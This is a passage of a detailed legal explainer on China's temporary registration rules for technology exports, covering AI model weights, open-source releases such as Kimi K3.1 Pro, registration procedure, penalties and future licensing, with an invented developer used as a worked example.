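The rules still apply if the files stay on a server in China but an engineer in London can open them, because the engineer can read and copy them, whereas an API customer sees only the model's answers. Joint research is also covered, since the spokesperson included research and development with foreign resources among the exports that may get automatic licences.

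The company can reduce the number of registrations by giving foreign staff access only to code that is not on the draft list. Code that the subsidiary writes in London has not been exported from China, and neither has code that a foreign engineer works on in Beijing, at least until the engineer takes it abroad. The Export Control Law could still apply in Beijing if the code is a dual-use item, because that law also covers supplies to foreign individuals.

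**A foreign investor takes control of a Chinese AI company.** This must be registered even if all the staff, code and servers stay in China. The announcement does not define "actual controller", but in Chinese company law the term means someone who can in practice direct a company through investment, agreements or other arrangements. A foreign fund that buys 60% of the shares would qualify. One that buys 15% with no special rights normally would not, but one with 30% could if its contract lets it appoint most of the board.

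The wording covers only a change (变更), so a company that already had a foreign parent on October 16 does not have to register for that reason alone. It is less clear whether registration is required when Chinese founders put a new Singapore holding company above their business. The founders still control the business, but the holding company is foreign, and the ministries did not explain whether they look at the holding company or the people who control it. This matters because such a move can come before a foreign takeover, as it did with Meta's purchase of Manus, a developer of AI agents.

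It is also uncertain who should register a takeover. The ministries require the technology exporter to register, but in a share sale the shareholders are selling, while the company owns the technology. The parties would do well to decide this in the purchase agreement and register before control passes.

### New open weights: Kimi K3.1 Pro

Publishing a model's weights for the first time is harder to fit into the four situations. The developer has no particular customer and does not know who will download the model. But anyone abroad can then install it, and MOFCOM would treat it as an export if the developer installed the model for a single bank abroad.

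First publication probably needs registration. A developer that publishes weights under an open licence authorises anyone to use them, including people abroad. MOFCOM's spokesperson also treated releasing AI technology as open source as an export, listing it among the exports that will qualify for automatic licences.

MiniMax's stock exchange filing supports this view. According to 第一财经's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026), the company described the registration as necessary (所需) for releasing certain models as open source and licensing them abroad. The registration covered some models MiniMax had recently released and others it had not yet released, so a developer can evidently register a model before launch.

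There is less evidence about DeepSeek. It comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a WeChat account affiliated with CCTV, which wrote on October 22 that DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered and then completed open-source release and overseas licensing. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that neither company immediately answered Reuters' requests for comment.

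The main argument against having to register a free public release is that the rules seem to be written for private deals. MOFCOM asks for the recipient, the destination and the expected value, but a free public release has no single recipient or destination and may have no price. The two companies could also have registered as a precaution. Still, MiniMax completed the process for open-source releases, so the form doesn't prevent registration.

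A developer probably cannot avoid the duty by publishing the weights only on a website in China. If people abroad can download them, the technology still leaves the country.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is a useful test case because the company first offered it as a service and published the weights later, both while temporary registration was in force. Moonshot released the model through its website, apps and API on October 23 US time, early on October 24 in Beijing, and promised to publish the full weights by November 4, according to 李's *月之暗面发布Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). 凤凰网's *月之暗面开源Kimi K3.1 Pro，登顶Agent Arena开放权重模型榜* (2026) reported that the weights went up on Hugging Face, an American model-sharing platform, on November 4 US time, or November 5 in Beijing. For about 12 days, people abroad could use the model but could not download it. Under MOFCOM's test, the technology left China only when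 Moonshot published the weights.

The model is clearly large enough to be on the draft list. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, well above the limit of 2 trillion, and one test is enough. The other two are less certain:

- **Compute:** The model uses 104 billion parameters for each token. By the usual formula, Moonshot would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. The formula leaves out reinforcement learning, which Moonshot used on a large scale for this version, as 金融界's *月之暗面发布Kimi K3.1 Pro，完整模型权重计划11月4日前开放* (2026) reports. The figures there do not include total training compute.
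- **Ranking:** The model came first among open-weight models but only 13th overall on Agent Arena, a ranking based on how well models handle users' real tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark that Moonshot cited at launch, it scored 65.7%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 58.2% and just behind Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. A developer could therefore reach different answers depending on which ranking it used.

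The exclusion for public technology is unlikely to cover the weights of K3.1 Pro. Moonshot could argue that much of the technology was already public, because it had published the weights of the earlier Kimi K3 in July and built K3.1 Pro on them. But it trained the new version much further and replaced some of the attention layers, the parts of the network that relate each token to others, as 问舟 explains.

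Moonshot therefore probably had to register before it published the weights, but it is unclear whether it did. 凤凰网's report on the weights does not mention a registration, and Yuyuan Tantian's post naming DeepSeek and MiniMax appeared before Moonshot released the model. Neither is evidence that Moonshot failed to register, since a company can register without announcing it.

Now that the weights are online, another Chinese company that installs an unmodified copy of K3.1 Pro for a foreign bank probably does not have to register, even though Moonshot probably had to when it first published them. The exclusion does not depend on whether the original developer registered the technology.

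## How to register, and what registration legally does

Exporters register online, through the technology trade application (技术贸易管理信息应用) on MOFCOM's unified platform for companies. MOFCOM attached the form to Announcement No. 48 as Annex 2. An exporter would normally go through these steps:

1. Decide whether the technology matches a draft entry and whether the deal is one of the four situations that require registration.
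2. Log in to the platform, or open a company account.
3. Fill in the Technology Export Information Registration Form (技术出口信息登记表).
4. Submit it before any of the technology leaves China, and save the confirmation.
5. Export the technology, and keep a record of what went out and when.

The first step, classifying the technology, usually takes the most work. The exporter is responsible for the classification, so it should record the basis for it, including the entry's code, the figure it compared with each limit, and the date it checked any ranking. An engineer should review this record, because the person who fills in the form may not know how many of a model's parameters are active.

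A company that registers ordinary technology contracts online may already have an account it can use. Other companies should open one well before the planned delivery, because the ministries allowed no grace period for setting one up.

The form asks mainly for:

- basic information about the exporter and the recipient
- the country or region of destination
- the technology and its intended use
- the expected value of the export

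The ministries let the platform's requirements override this list, so MOFCOM can add a field without a new announcement. The live form is therefore safer to work from than a saved copy of Annex 2.

A developer has to register before the export, and software can leave the country in minutes. The developer should therefore register before sending a customer a private link to a model, or before opening accounts for engineers abroad to read code on a server in China.

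The announcement has no rule on record-keeping, but an exporter would still do well to keep the classification note, the contract, the submitted form, the confirmation and a delivery log. If it decides not to register because the technology is already public, it would also do well to keep a dated copy of the public version. Two years is a sensible minimum for keeping these records, since under China's Administrative Penalty Law the authorities generally can't fine a company for a violation that went undetected for that long. For a continuing violation, the two years start when it ends.

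### One form or several

An exporter may put several technologies on one form if it plans to export them to the same recipient at one time. Otherwise it should, "in principle", use separate forms.

For example, a developer that delivers a model and a listed agent system to one customer in the same shipment can register both on one form. If the agent system follows three months later, it needs its own form. The developer also needs a separate form for each customer, even if they receive the same model. Two subsidiaries of one foreign group probably count as separate customers, because each is a separate legal entity.

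The rule is harder to apply to a licence with regular updates. The parties could describe the initial model and the planned updates as one export, but updates spread over three years don't fit the phrase "at one time" (一次性) well. A reasonable approach is to describe the updates on the first form and register again when an update is substantially new, such as a larger model or training code the customer did not have. The words "in principle" leave room for MOFCOM to accept something simpler, so a company with monthly updates should ask MOFCOM whether it will.

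### A sample entry

Suppose Lanting Intelligence, an invented developer in Hangzhou, licenses its largest language model to an invented bank in Singapore, which will run the model in its own data centre. Nobody has published the model's weights. The main entries might look like this:

| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Exporter | Lanting Intelligence (Hangzhou) Co., Ltd., with its company code and a contact person |
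| Recipient | Harbour Lane Bank Ltd., with its Singapore registration number, address and a contact person |
| Destination | Singapore |
| Technology | Weights and deployment code of the language model Lanting-4 (draft entry 266504X). 2.4 trillion parameters in total, 60 billion active; about 9 × 10²⁴ training operations |
| Use | Summarising loan files and answering staff questions on the bank's own servers. No sublicensing |
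| Expected value | 13.5 million yuan: 4 million a year for three years, plus 1.5 million for installation |

The technology field is the most important one. If an exporter wrote only "AI software" there, officials would learn almost nothing, and the exporter would find it hard to show later that the registration covered the weights. Lanting's entry identifies the files and shows that the model is on the draft list because it exceeds the size limit, although its training compute is far below the other numerical limit.

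The value is an estimate, so Lanting can add up the fees it expects over the whole licence. The ministries did not explain how to correct a form if the price changes, though a small difference seems harmless. If the bank later wants a copy for its Sydney branch, Lanting should register again, since the destination is new and the second delivery happens at another time.

### May the exporter go ahead after registering?

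An exporter must register before it exports, but it can probably export as soon as it has registered. Neither the announcement nor the answers of MOFCOM's spokesperson mention an approval step, a waiting period or a ground for refusal. Restricted technology, by contrast, requires a licence, and exporters apply for it in two phases, starting with a letter of intent, according to CTILS's *FAQs regarding China Technology Import and Export Control*.

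China's Administrative Licensing Law supports the same reading. It defines a licence as permission that an authority grants after examining an application. Ministries can't create a new licence by announcement alone, because they need a law, a State Council regulation or a State Council decision. If MOFCOM could refuse a registration because it disliked the deal, the registration would look a lot like a licence that lacked this legal basis. Even if the State Council approved the announcement, the ministries published no State Council decision creating a licence.

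It is less clear when the exporter may go ahead. Unlike the rules on ordinary contract registration, the announcement sets no deadline for officials and provides for no certificate. The exporter has arguably done its duty once it submits a complete form, but the Chinese word for registration (登记) can also mean the authority's act of entering something in its records, in which case a pending form is not yet a registration. MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had "completed" the procedure, which suggests that a company can tell when the procedure is finished, and it is safer to wait until then.

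Registration may be quick. By late on October 22, six days after the announcement, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered, according to *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), by the CCTV-affiliated account Yuyuan Tantian. Both companies are prominent, though, and a small exporter with an unusual deal might wait longer.

Officials could also delay a deal without refusing it, by returning the form with questions about the recipient or the use, or by leaving it pending. Because the announcement sets no deadline, the exporter would find it hard to show that officials were late. Chinese law lets companies challenge an authority that fails to perform a legal duty, but a developer that will soon need export licences from the same ministry has good reason to avoid a lawsuit.

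### Other ways to stop a deal

Registration lets MOFCOM learn of a deal before it happens, and the government can then use other powers. The most direct is a temporary ban or restriction, which Article 20 of the Foreign Trade Law allows with the State Council's approval.

The Export Control Law gives officials a narrower power. MOFCOM can notify an exporter that an item may endanger national security or be used for terrorism or weapons of mass destruction, and the exporter then needs a licence even if the item is on no control list. An exporter that knows, or should know, of such a risk needs a licence even without a notice. Lanting's sale to a bank is unlikely to present such a risk. If the same model were going to a foreign drone manufacturer, the entry in the form's "use" field might be enough to prompt a notice.

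MOFCOM has shown that it can act quickly under this law. In July 2026, it responded to European sanctions by putting 14 EU entities on its export control list within about 24 hours, according to Jeff Yao, a partner at the law firm AllBright, in CTILS's *China's Export Control and Counter-Sanctions Regime* (2026). That was retaliation against foreign companies, and a case against a Chinese developer could proceed differently, but officials might still be able to stop a delivery two days after registration.

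Yao also describes a newer power that seems less suited to stopping a single deal. Under Articles 41 and 42 of the revised Foreign Trade Law, MOFCOM can investigate whether goods, technology or services threaten national security. It opened the first such investigation on August 5, 2026, into imported printers and copiers with foreign system software. The procedure can include questionnaires, hearings and on-site checks, so it would probably take too long to stop a model from being exported the following week.

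If a foreign investor is buying a Chinese AI company, the government can also examine the purchase under its rules on security review of foreign investment. Registering the change of control does not replace that review.

### Technologies the ministries intend to ban

The duty to register applies to all the technologies in Annex 1, including the 14 that the ministries intend to prohibit. The announcement doesn't distinguish between the two proposed classes. As written, it therefore means a company may still export a technology due for prohibition if it registers first, unless another law already prevents it.

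Comments from Liu Hongmei, a lawyer at the Beijing firm Dacheng who took part in the consultations, fit this reading. Liu told Yuyuan Tantian that once the new rules take effect, companies may not export prohibited technologies but can apply for licences to export restricted ones. Both Liu's comments and the announcement place the ban in the future, but Liu did not discuss whether officials would tolerate a sale before then.

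Registration can guard against export risks, as MOFCOM wants, even if it cannot itself stop a dangerous sale. It can alert officials in time for them to use their other powers.

In AI, the opening is also narrower than it looks, because existing laws already cover much of what the ministries want to prohibit:

- **Malicious code:** Chinese criminal law punishes people who supply programs made specially for breaking into computer systems or illegally controlling them. A company that sells an automated generator of such programs could be committing a crime, whatever it registers. A method for producing variants of known viruses, sold to an antivirus company to test its product, is a harder case.
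- **Models trained on core data:** The Data Security Law requires stricter protection for core data. Models can reproduce parts of their training text, so officials could treat exporting the weights as exporting some of the data.
- **Agents for highly sensitive settings:** An agent built for the armed forces may be a military item under the Export Control Law, and its design may contain state secrets. An agent built to run a civilian power grid might not fall under either set of rules.

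The production technology for perovskite solar modules is a clearer example of the opening. It is mainly commercial, and the ministries plan to ban its export. If no existing Catalogue entry or dual-use control covers a particular process, its owner could apparently register a sale to a foreign manufacturer now and complete it before the ministries adopt the ban.

Such a sale would still be risky, because the seller would be telling MOFCOM that it was exporting a technology that MOFCOM already considers too sensitive to leave China, and a temporary ban could follow. The announcement also contains no guarantee that a registered deal may continue after adoption. A buyer would be wise to pay in stages and insist on a refund if the government stops the transfer.

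The Regulation on Outbound Investment, in force since July 1, 2026, may also apply to a company that plans to move the technology to its own foreign subsidiary. According to Yao, Article 13 of that regulation prohibits Chinese investors from exporting or using technology that is subject to a state export ban. It does not seem to cover a ban that is only proposed. If the proposed ban is adopted, the company could face penalties under both sets of rules. The penalties for investors include fines and bans on further investment.

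### Penalties

It is unclear whether a company can be fined simply for failing to register. The announcement contains no penalty, and the spokesperson did not mention one. The ministries could not have created a fine in the announcement, because under the Administrative Penalty Law only laws, regulations or formal ministerial rules can do so.

The most likely basis for a fine is Article 73 of the Foreign Trade Law, but it applies only if temporary registration is one of the "necessary measures" under Article 18. A company contesting a fine could argue that the ministries never identified registration as such a measure. MOFCOM could answer that it cited Article 18 and that the duty to register fits no other part of that article. MOFCOM's argument looks stronger, but no published case has tested it.

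The current text of Article 73 is the right basis for estimating a company's exposure to penalties. Older guides often quote the previous Foreign Trade Law, which set fines for banned or unlicensed technology exports at one to five times the illegal gains, or 10,000 to 50,000 yuan if the gains were below 10,000 yuan. Those fines predate the power to take "other necessary measures" and were never meant for a registration duty like this one.

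The State Council's Regulations on technology trade contain their own penalties, but these are poorly suited to the new registration duty. The table compares them with the penalties for two separate violations that an exporter could commit in the same deal.

| Violation | Main penalty | Does it apply to a failure to register? |
|---|---|---|
| Exporting a prohibited technology, or a restricted one without a licence (Regulations) | Loss of the illegal gains and a fine of 1 to 5 times those gains | No, unless an existing Catalogue entry covers the technology |
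| Exceeding the scope of an export licence (Regulations) | Loss of the illegal gains and a fine of 1 to 3 times those gains | No, because there is no licence |
| Obtaining ordinary contract registration by deception (Regulations) | Loss of the certificate, and suspension or loss of permission to trade | Not directly, because this is a different registration |
| Exporting a controlled dual-use item without a licence (Export Control Law) | Loss of the illegal gains and a fine of 5 to 10 times the turnover, or 500,000 to 5 million yuan if the turnover is below 500,000 | No, but it applies to dual-use items whether or not the company registered |
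| Illegally sending important data abroad (Data Security Law) | Usually 100,000 to 1 million yuan, and 1 million to 10 million in serious cases | No, but it applies to the data whether or not the company registered |

If Lanting's model were a controlled dual-use item and the authorities counted the full 13.5 million yuan as turnover, the fine under the Export Control Law would be between 67.5 million and 135 million yuan. Registering the deal under Announcement No. 48 would not reduce the fine.

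False statements on the form raise a similar problem. The rule against obtaining a contract registration by deception was written for the ordinary certificate, and applying it to the new form would be hard to justify. MOFCOM could more easily argue that a form does not count as registration if it is seriously false, for example if it names a trading company in Dubai as the recipient when the weights are going to a customer elsewhere. Article 73 might then apply as if the exporter had never filed. A lie about the destination or use could also count against the exporter in a dual-use case by suggesting that it knew of the risk.

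Honest mistakes should carry less risk. Under the Administrative Penalty Law, the authorities don't impose a penalty if the company can prove it was not at fault, or if the violation was minor, harmless and corrected in time. This is another reason to keep the classification note. A company that discovers an unregistered export should normally stop further deliveries, get legal advice and contact MOFCOM, since waiting makes it harder to claim the mistake was innocent.

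Failing to register probably does not make the contract void. Under Chinese law, a contract can be void if it breaks a mandatory rule in a law or a State Council regulation, and the announcement is neither. The foreign customer may still have a claim if the Chinese developer promised to complete all necessary procedures and did not.

### Common errors

Registration is easy to mistake for government clearance, and press coverage has encouraged the mistake. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) reported that the two companies had won state approval, and Stan wrote that they had cleared the export controls. The original Chinese post reports only that the companies carried out the registration procedures (履行登记手续) and completed their releases and licensing.

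Stan also quoted the account as saying AI companies could continue their commercial work "as usual". In the Chinese post, that sentence directly follows a list of services outside the controls, such as API access and apps, so it reassures companies that sell access to their models. It does not mean the government has approved every transfer a company registers.

Companies tend to make this error in contracts. A developer may promise a customer that it has "obtained all Chinese government approvals" when it has only a registration. A more accurate clause would say that the developer has registered the export under Announcement No. 48, and would list any licences separately.

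Companies can also overlook a deal that was already under way on October 16. A sales department may consider a contract from August finished because the customer has signed and paid, while engineers are still sending new versions of the model. Comparing the delivery log with the registrations will reveal any transfers after October 16 that have no matching form. Asking the engineers which foreign customers still receive files can also help, because the list of signed contracts will not show this.

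A third error is to register the technology but overlook other approvals the deal may need. When the ministries reissued the Catalogue in December 2023, their notice repeated that dual-use technologies fall under export control. A model for analysing satellite images might therefore need a dual-use licence as well as registration. The warning signs are often on the registration form, such as a defence contractor as the recipient or a use that involves drones.

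A model package often includes data, which is easy to overlook. For example, a developer might send a foreign hospital a model's weights along with a few thousand Chinese patient records for testing. The weights may need temporary registration, while the records fall under the rules on sending personal information and important data abroad. Removing the records before delivery is usually simpler than getting approval to send them.

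The developer also needs to check the recipient. Yao recommends continuously screening business partners against China's export control and sanctions lists, and following MOFCOM's announcements, which now come almost daily. A customer could be added to a list between registration and delivery.

### Practice since October 16

Only the registrations of DeepSeek and MiniMax have been widely reported so far. By early December 2026, there were no public reports of a refused registration, a deal stopped after registration or a fine for failing to register. The lack of reports is weak evidence that MOFCOM is lenient, because the requirement was only seven weeks old and a company that withdrew a deal after a call from an official would have little reason to announce it.

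Some in the industry think DeepSeek's and MiniMax's registrations will help other AI developers. 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) quotes the founder of an AI start-up that sells to foreign businesses, who said small companies had previously had to judge the limits themselves and so often held back abroad. The founder expected other developers to use the two registrations as a model. An analyst at a large brokerage thought they would also reassure foreign customers who had been waiting to see whether Chinese models carried legal risks.

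Other developers have little to use as a model so far, because MiniMax's public statement doesn't show how many forms the company filed, how it described the models or what it entered as the recipient of an open-source release. According to Yuyuan Tantian, companies are now more concerned with whether clearer operating instructions will follow.

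## From the comment deadline to the final rules

The public had until November 15, 2026 to comment on the draft additions. The ministries have set no date for adopting them. By early December they had published neither a final list nor a second draft, so exporters still had to register.

### Comments on the draft

Anyone could send comments by email, fax or post to MOFCOM's Bureau of Security and Control, the office that issued Announcement No. 48. Commenters had to give a contact person, their organisation and contact details. A company or association that commented in its own name also had to add its official seal.

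The ministries asked for views on the range of technologies, the technical limits, the controls and the simplified procedures. Many of the open questions about AI concern these topics. For example, a developer could have asked which rankings decide whether a model is in the global top ten, or whether servers it rents abroad count as its own.

By early December there were no widely reported submissions from companies, chambers of commerce or researchers. The announcement does not commit the ministries to publishing or answering the comments, so the public may never learn who commented or what they asked for.

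Large Chinese companies had been able to make their case earlier and in private. MOFCOM's spokesperson said the ministries had already consulted research institutes, industry bodies and major companies, and described the public round as a way to hear from a wider group. In July, officials discussed new export limits and tougher penalties for stealing AI technology with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). People in the industry reportedly told regulators that stricter rules might hold back innovation and cause Chinese developers to lose users abroad, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*.

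The July talks covered possible limits on foreigners' access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The October draft does not control access through an API. The companies may have successfully argued for this before the public consultation began, but no published record explains the difference.

Public comments have changed a draft before. In their 2023 revision, the ministries narrowed or clarified some of the new-technology entries they had proposed a year earlier, partly in response to industry, according to the law firm Han Kun's *因时而变* (2024). The final Catalogue had 134 entries, down from 164 in the 2020 version. Han Kun thought the changes helped internet, AI, solar, biomedical and self-driving companies that wanted to expand abroad, but warned makers of high-performance drones that their restrictions had tightened.

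The limits in the current draft could therefore still change. A developer whose model has just over 2 trillion parameters has to register now but may not need a licence later.

### The forecast of adoption before 2027

China could finalise the proposals before 2027 and then publish guidance on carrying them out. EconoTimes' *China Proposes Export Controls on 23 AI Technologies in Wider Draft* (2026), published on October 28, attributes this forecast to Reuters, which cited one unnamed person familiar with the discussions.

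The Reuters story that AsiaOne published on October 17 contains no such forecast. It says only that exporters must register until final rules come out after the consultation. The forecast therefore seems to come from a different Reuters story or a later version. Its exact wording matters because "could" is much weaker than "will", and a list adopted in January 2027 would already be later than forecast.

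The ministries' last two revisions took much longer than the forecast allows:

| Draft published | Adopted | Days between | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 30, 2022 | December 21, 2023 | 356 | 34 entries removed, 4 added, 37 modified |
| January 2, 2025 | July 15, 2025 | 194 | 3 entries removed, 1 added, 1 modified |
| October 16, 2026 | By December 31, 2026, if the forecast is right | 76 at most | 40 additions proposed |

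The 2023 figures for changes come from Han Kun, and the 2025 figures come from China Daily's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* (2025). The ministries would adopt the current draft on April 28, 2027 if it took as long as the 2025 draft, or on October 7, 2027 if it took as long as the 2023 one.

Two cases are too few to establish a normal pace, but the 2025 revision suggests that the final rules may not come quickly. The ministries needed more than six months for five changes then, and they have now proposed 40 additions, some of which depend on tests that nobody has applied before.

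This round might still go faster. The 2023 revision overhauled the whole Catalogue, whereas this draft only adds technologies in three fields. The ministries had also done much of their consultation with industry before publishing the draft. That may be less of an advantage than it sounds, because officials also consulted industry associations and academics during the 2025 revision, according to China Daily.

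A better reason to hurry is that companies can apparently still register and export technology that the ministries plan to ban, and more of it could leave China the longer the ministries wait. But MOFCOM now learns of deals before they happen and can use its other powers against the worst of them, so it can take more time over the limits.

Relations with the United States could bring the date forward or push it back. *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) reports that on November 17, two days after the comment period closed, China promised "necessary measures" in response to new US curbs on its access to AI chips. Adopting the list would be one way to respond. But Xi Jinping and Donald Trump were due to meet in Shenzhen within days, and the deadline for a minerals deal was approaching, which gave China a reason to avoid a new dispute. Wendy Cutler, a former US trade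 negotiator, had already warned in October that the United States might respond to the draft with its own restrictions, according to China Money Network.

Adoption in the first half of 2027 would fit the timing of the earlier revisions better than adoption in December 2026. Exporters may not have that long, though, and they may get no notice. The ministries put both the 2023 and the 2025 revisions into force on the day they published them. The 2025 notice, Announcement No. 28, is two sentences long and has no grace period.

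### What changes at adoption

Temporary registration ends when the revised Catalogue takes effect. If the ministries publish the Catalogue with a later starting date, exporters must keep registering until that date.

From then on, nobody may export the newly prohibited technologies, even with an earlier registration, and exporters need a licence for the restricted ones. If the ministries drop a technology from the draft, its exporter only has to register the contract in the ordinary way.

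Officials can delay a registered export today, but they have no clear power to refuse the registration. They can refuse a licence, and the penalties under licensing are also clearer because the Regulations' existing fines for banned or unlicensed exports would apply.

After the rules were adopted, MOFCOM's spokesperson described the exemption for API access to a restricted model as part of them. Offering such access should therefore become safer for providers, who would no longer have to infer that the exemption applies.

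### How to get a licence

The Catalogue does not explain how officials review an application, as CSET notes. The procedure is in the Regulations and in more detailed rules that MOFCOM and MOST issued in 2009. It has two stages, with negotiations between them:

1. **The exporter applies for permission to negotiate.** It sends in an application describing the technology and the planned export. Commerce officials review the trade side, including whether the export fits China's trade and industrial policy, while science officials review the technology, including any danger to national security. They have 30 working days to decide.
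2. **The exporter receives a letter of intent.** Only now may it hold substantive negotiations with the foreign customer and sign a contract. The letter is valid for three years.
3. **The exporter applies for the licence itself.** It submits the letter of intent, a copy of the signed contract, a list of the technical material it will export, and proof of both parties' legal status. Officials check that the contract is genuine and have 15 working days to decide.
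4. **The exporter receives the licence.** The contract takes effect on the day officials issue it. The exporter can then deliver the technology, and it uses the licence to deal with banks, customs, and the tax and foreign exchange authorities.

The two reviews can take up to 45 working days, or about nine weeks without public holidays, plus the time needed to negotiate the contract. The wait can be longer if the technology needs a secrecy review, which has separate rules, or an expert assessment, which an AI model may well need. Under the Administrative Licensing Law, the time officials spend on expert assessment does not count towards the review limits.

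The Regulations give the decision to MOFCOM, acting with MOST. Under the 2009 rules, however, exporters apply to their province's commerce department, which reviews the application with the province's science department. The ministries have not announced whether they will leave decisions about the largest AI models to the provinces. They may prefer to decide these cases in Beijing, since a provincial office may have little experience judging whether a model's training code is sensitive.

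The order of the steps will be awkward for AI companies. At present, a developer can agree on a price and delivery date with a foreign bank and register just before it sends the weights. After adoption, it would need the letter of intent before "substantive negotiations" (实质性谈判) begin, a term the Regulations do not define. A developer could probably give a general product presentation without the letter, but would probably need it before bargaining over the price and the files to be delivered.

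If the main terms of a licensed contract change, the exporter has to apply again. A developer that plans to send new versions of a model should, as far as it can, describe them in the original application and include them in the list of technical material. Officials may not accept a vague entry such as "future models", but an entry for quarterly versions of the same model, with an upper limit on its size, seems reasonable to try.

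A dual-use licence is separate, and JETRO's *輸出禁止・輸出制限技術目録の改正* (2025), a guide from Japan's trade promotion agency, compares the two. MOFCOM has 45 working days to decide on a dual-use application, the same as the two stages above combined. An exporter whose technology falls under both regimes should start both applications early.

### Automatic licences

For some exports of restricted AI technology, the ministries plan a much quicker route. MOFCOM's spokesperson said that automatic licences and similar simplifications would "basically" let companies export as soon as they file (即报即出), and named five cases:

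- **Releasing AI technology as open source.** This would include publishing the weights of a new model that is on the restricted list.
- **A Chinese company's own computing centres abroad.** The company must both build and run the centre (自建自营). A cluster it rents from a foreign owner does not fit that description.
- **Chip fabrication abroad.** A Chinese chip designer has to send its finished design to a factory, and the factory may be in another country. The design itself would be a restricted technology at 14 nanometres or below.
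- **Joint research using foreign resources.** An example would be a Chinese lab that shares training code with a foreign university in order to use its computers.
- **Work on international standards.** Engineers who propose a technical standard often have to disclose how their own technology works.

The list is not complete, because the spokesperson ended it with "and other such cases" (等情形). In a separate answer, the spokesperson said a company installing a restricted model on its own cloud abroad may also get an automatic licence if the risk is relatively controllable. The spokesperson worded this more cautiously, which leaves officials room to refuse if, for example, the servers are in a country they distrust.

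No licence, automatic or otherwise, is available for technology on the banned list, so a company could not use the open-source route to publish a tool that generates malicious code.

The exporter still has to file, so a developer needs an automatic licence to publish new weights. But once the weights are public, anyone can pass them on.

It is unclear how the quick route will work. The Regulations have no automatic licence for technology, and their two-stage procedure does not suit most of the cases above. An open-source release involves no negotiation with a foreign customer and no signed contract. The ministries could approve both stages at once, since 30 and 15 working days are upper limits, but they would still need something in place of the contract. A copy of the open licence and a list of the files would be an obvious choice.

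The order in the Reuters forecast matters because, if guidance comes only after the list, there could be days or weeks when the law requires a licence to publish large open models but nobody knows how to get the automatic licence. A developer planning a release in that period should ask MOFCOM beforehand.

MiniMax could face this problem because its October registration covered some models it had not yet released. If one of them is on the restricted list and still unreleased when the final rules are adopted, the registration will probably no longer be enough, and MiniMax would need an automatic licence before publishing the weights.

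### A deal that is unfinished at adoption

Adoption could interrupt an ordinary sale by Lanting Intelligence, the invented developer from Hangzhou. Suppose Lanting signs its three-year contract with the bank in Singapore in early December 2026, registers on December 14 and delivers its model's weights on December 21. The contract also promises a substantially improved version in March 2027 and help from Lanting's engineers throughout.

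The ministries then adopt the draft unchanged on Friday, January 29, 2027, with immediate effect. Lanting's model has 2.4 trillion parameters, so it is now a restricted technology.

The bank can probably go on using the weights already in Singapore until the contract ends, because Lanting exported them lawfully and Chinese law does not normally apply new rules to past conduct. One could argue that Lanting is still "authorising use abroad" every day and therefore needs a licence to continue. But that reading would make the bank's use unlawful immediately, and nothing in the announcement suggests that the ministries want that.

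The bank's remaining payments should not need a licence either, because they transfer no technology. Lanting's bank in China may still ask for one when the money arrives in 2028, since the contract will by then cover restricted technology. Lanting should keep its ordinary contract certificate from December and the delivery log to show that it sent the weights before adoption.

The March version almost certainly needs a licence. The Regulations prohibit unlicensed exports of restricted technology, and this export would happen after adoption, even though the contract predates it. The ministries also applied temporary registration to exports that had begun but were not complete, so they evidently don't see an existing contract as a reason to exempt later deliveries.

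It is less clear how Lanting would apply. The procedure requires a letter of intent before the parties negotiate and sign, but they signed in December, when none was required. Officials could accept the existing contract and issue both documents, or ask the parties to sign a new contract for the March version. The announcement has no rule for this, and neither did the notice for the 2025 revision.

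The delay could be serious in either case. If Lanting applied on Monday, February 1, and officials used all the time allowed for both stages, it might not have a licence until mid-April because of the Spring Festival holiday. It would then miss the March deadline even if officials approved everything. An automatic licence is unlikely because the model runs in the bank's data centre rather than on Lanting's own cloud.

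**The engineers' help** is the hardest part to classify. Restarting a crashed server transfers no restricted technology, but teaching the bank's staff to optimise the model might, because the draft entry covers optimisation know-how. MOFCOM's approach to solar power suggests it will take a broad view. The spokesperson said that solar technology often leaves China while a company installs, adjusts, improves or upgrades a production line abroad, and that companies doing such work must apply for a technology export licence. The statement applies only to solar power, but installing and upgrading an AI model is similar enough that Lanting should limit its help to routine maintenance until it has a licence or an answer from MOFCOM.

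If the ministries raised the size limit to 3 trillion parameters before adopting the draft, Lanting's model would no longer meet the size test, and its training compute is far below the other numerical limit. Lanting could then deliver the March version without a licence, unless the model was in the global top ten at the time.

If the ministries had moved the technology to the prohibited list instead, Lanting could not deliver the new version. The bank would keep the old one and probably want a partial refund.

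TikTok is the best-known example of a deal affected by a new list partway through. When the ministries restricted personalised recommendation technology in August 2020, Microsoft and Oracle had already made rival bids for the app's US business. Another group had just offered $20 billion for TikTok's operations in several countries, Taipei Times (2020) reported. It was unclear at first whether the new rules would affect a sale, but a trade expert cited by the state news agency Xinhua advised ByteDance to study them "seriously and cautiously". ByteDance applied to Beijing's commerce bureau for a licence the following month. The comparison with Lanting is limited because ByteDance was still negotiating, whereas Lanting has signed and partly performed its contract. But the case shows that a company can need permission for a deal that required none when the talks began.

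Companies can prepare for this in their contracts. Lanting could promise the March version "subject to any export licence required at the time of delivery", allow extra months to get the licence, and agree on a refund if officials refuse it. It could also deliver finished work in December instead of holding it for a later release. The bank's simplest protection is to pay for each version only when it arrives.

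## Is the regime a switch or a wall?

The Indian Express has argued that China's new regime is a switch rather than a wall, because technology keeps flowing out for now while the government gains the means to stop it. This describes well how the rules treat most technology that has not yet left China. It fits less well for the technologies the ministries plan to ban, and it doesn't fit model weights already on computers abroad.

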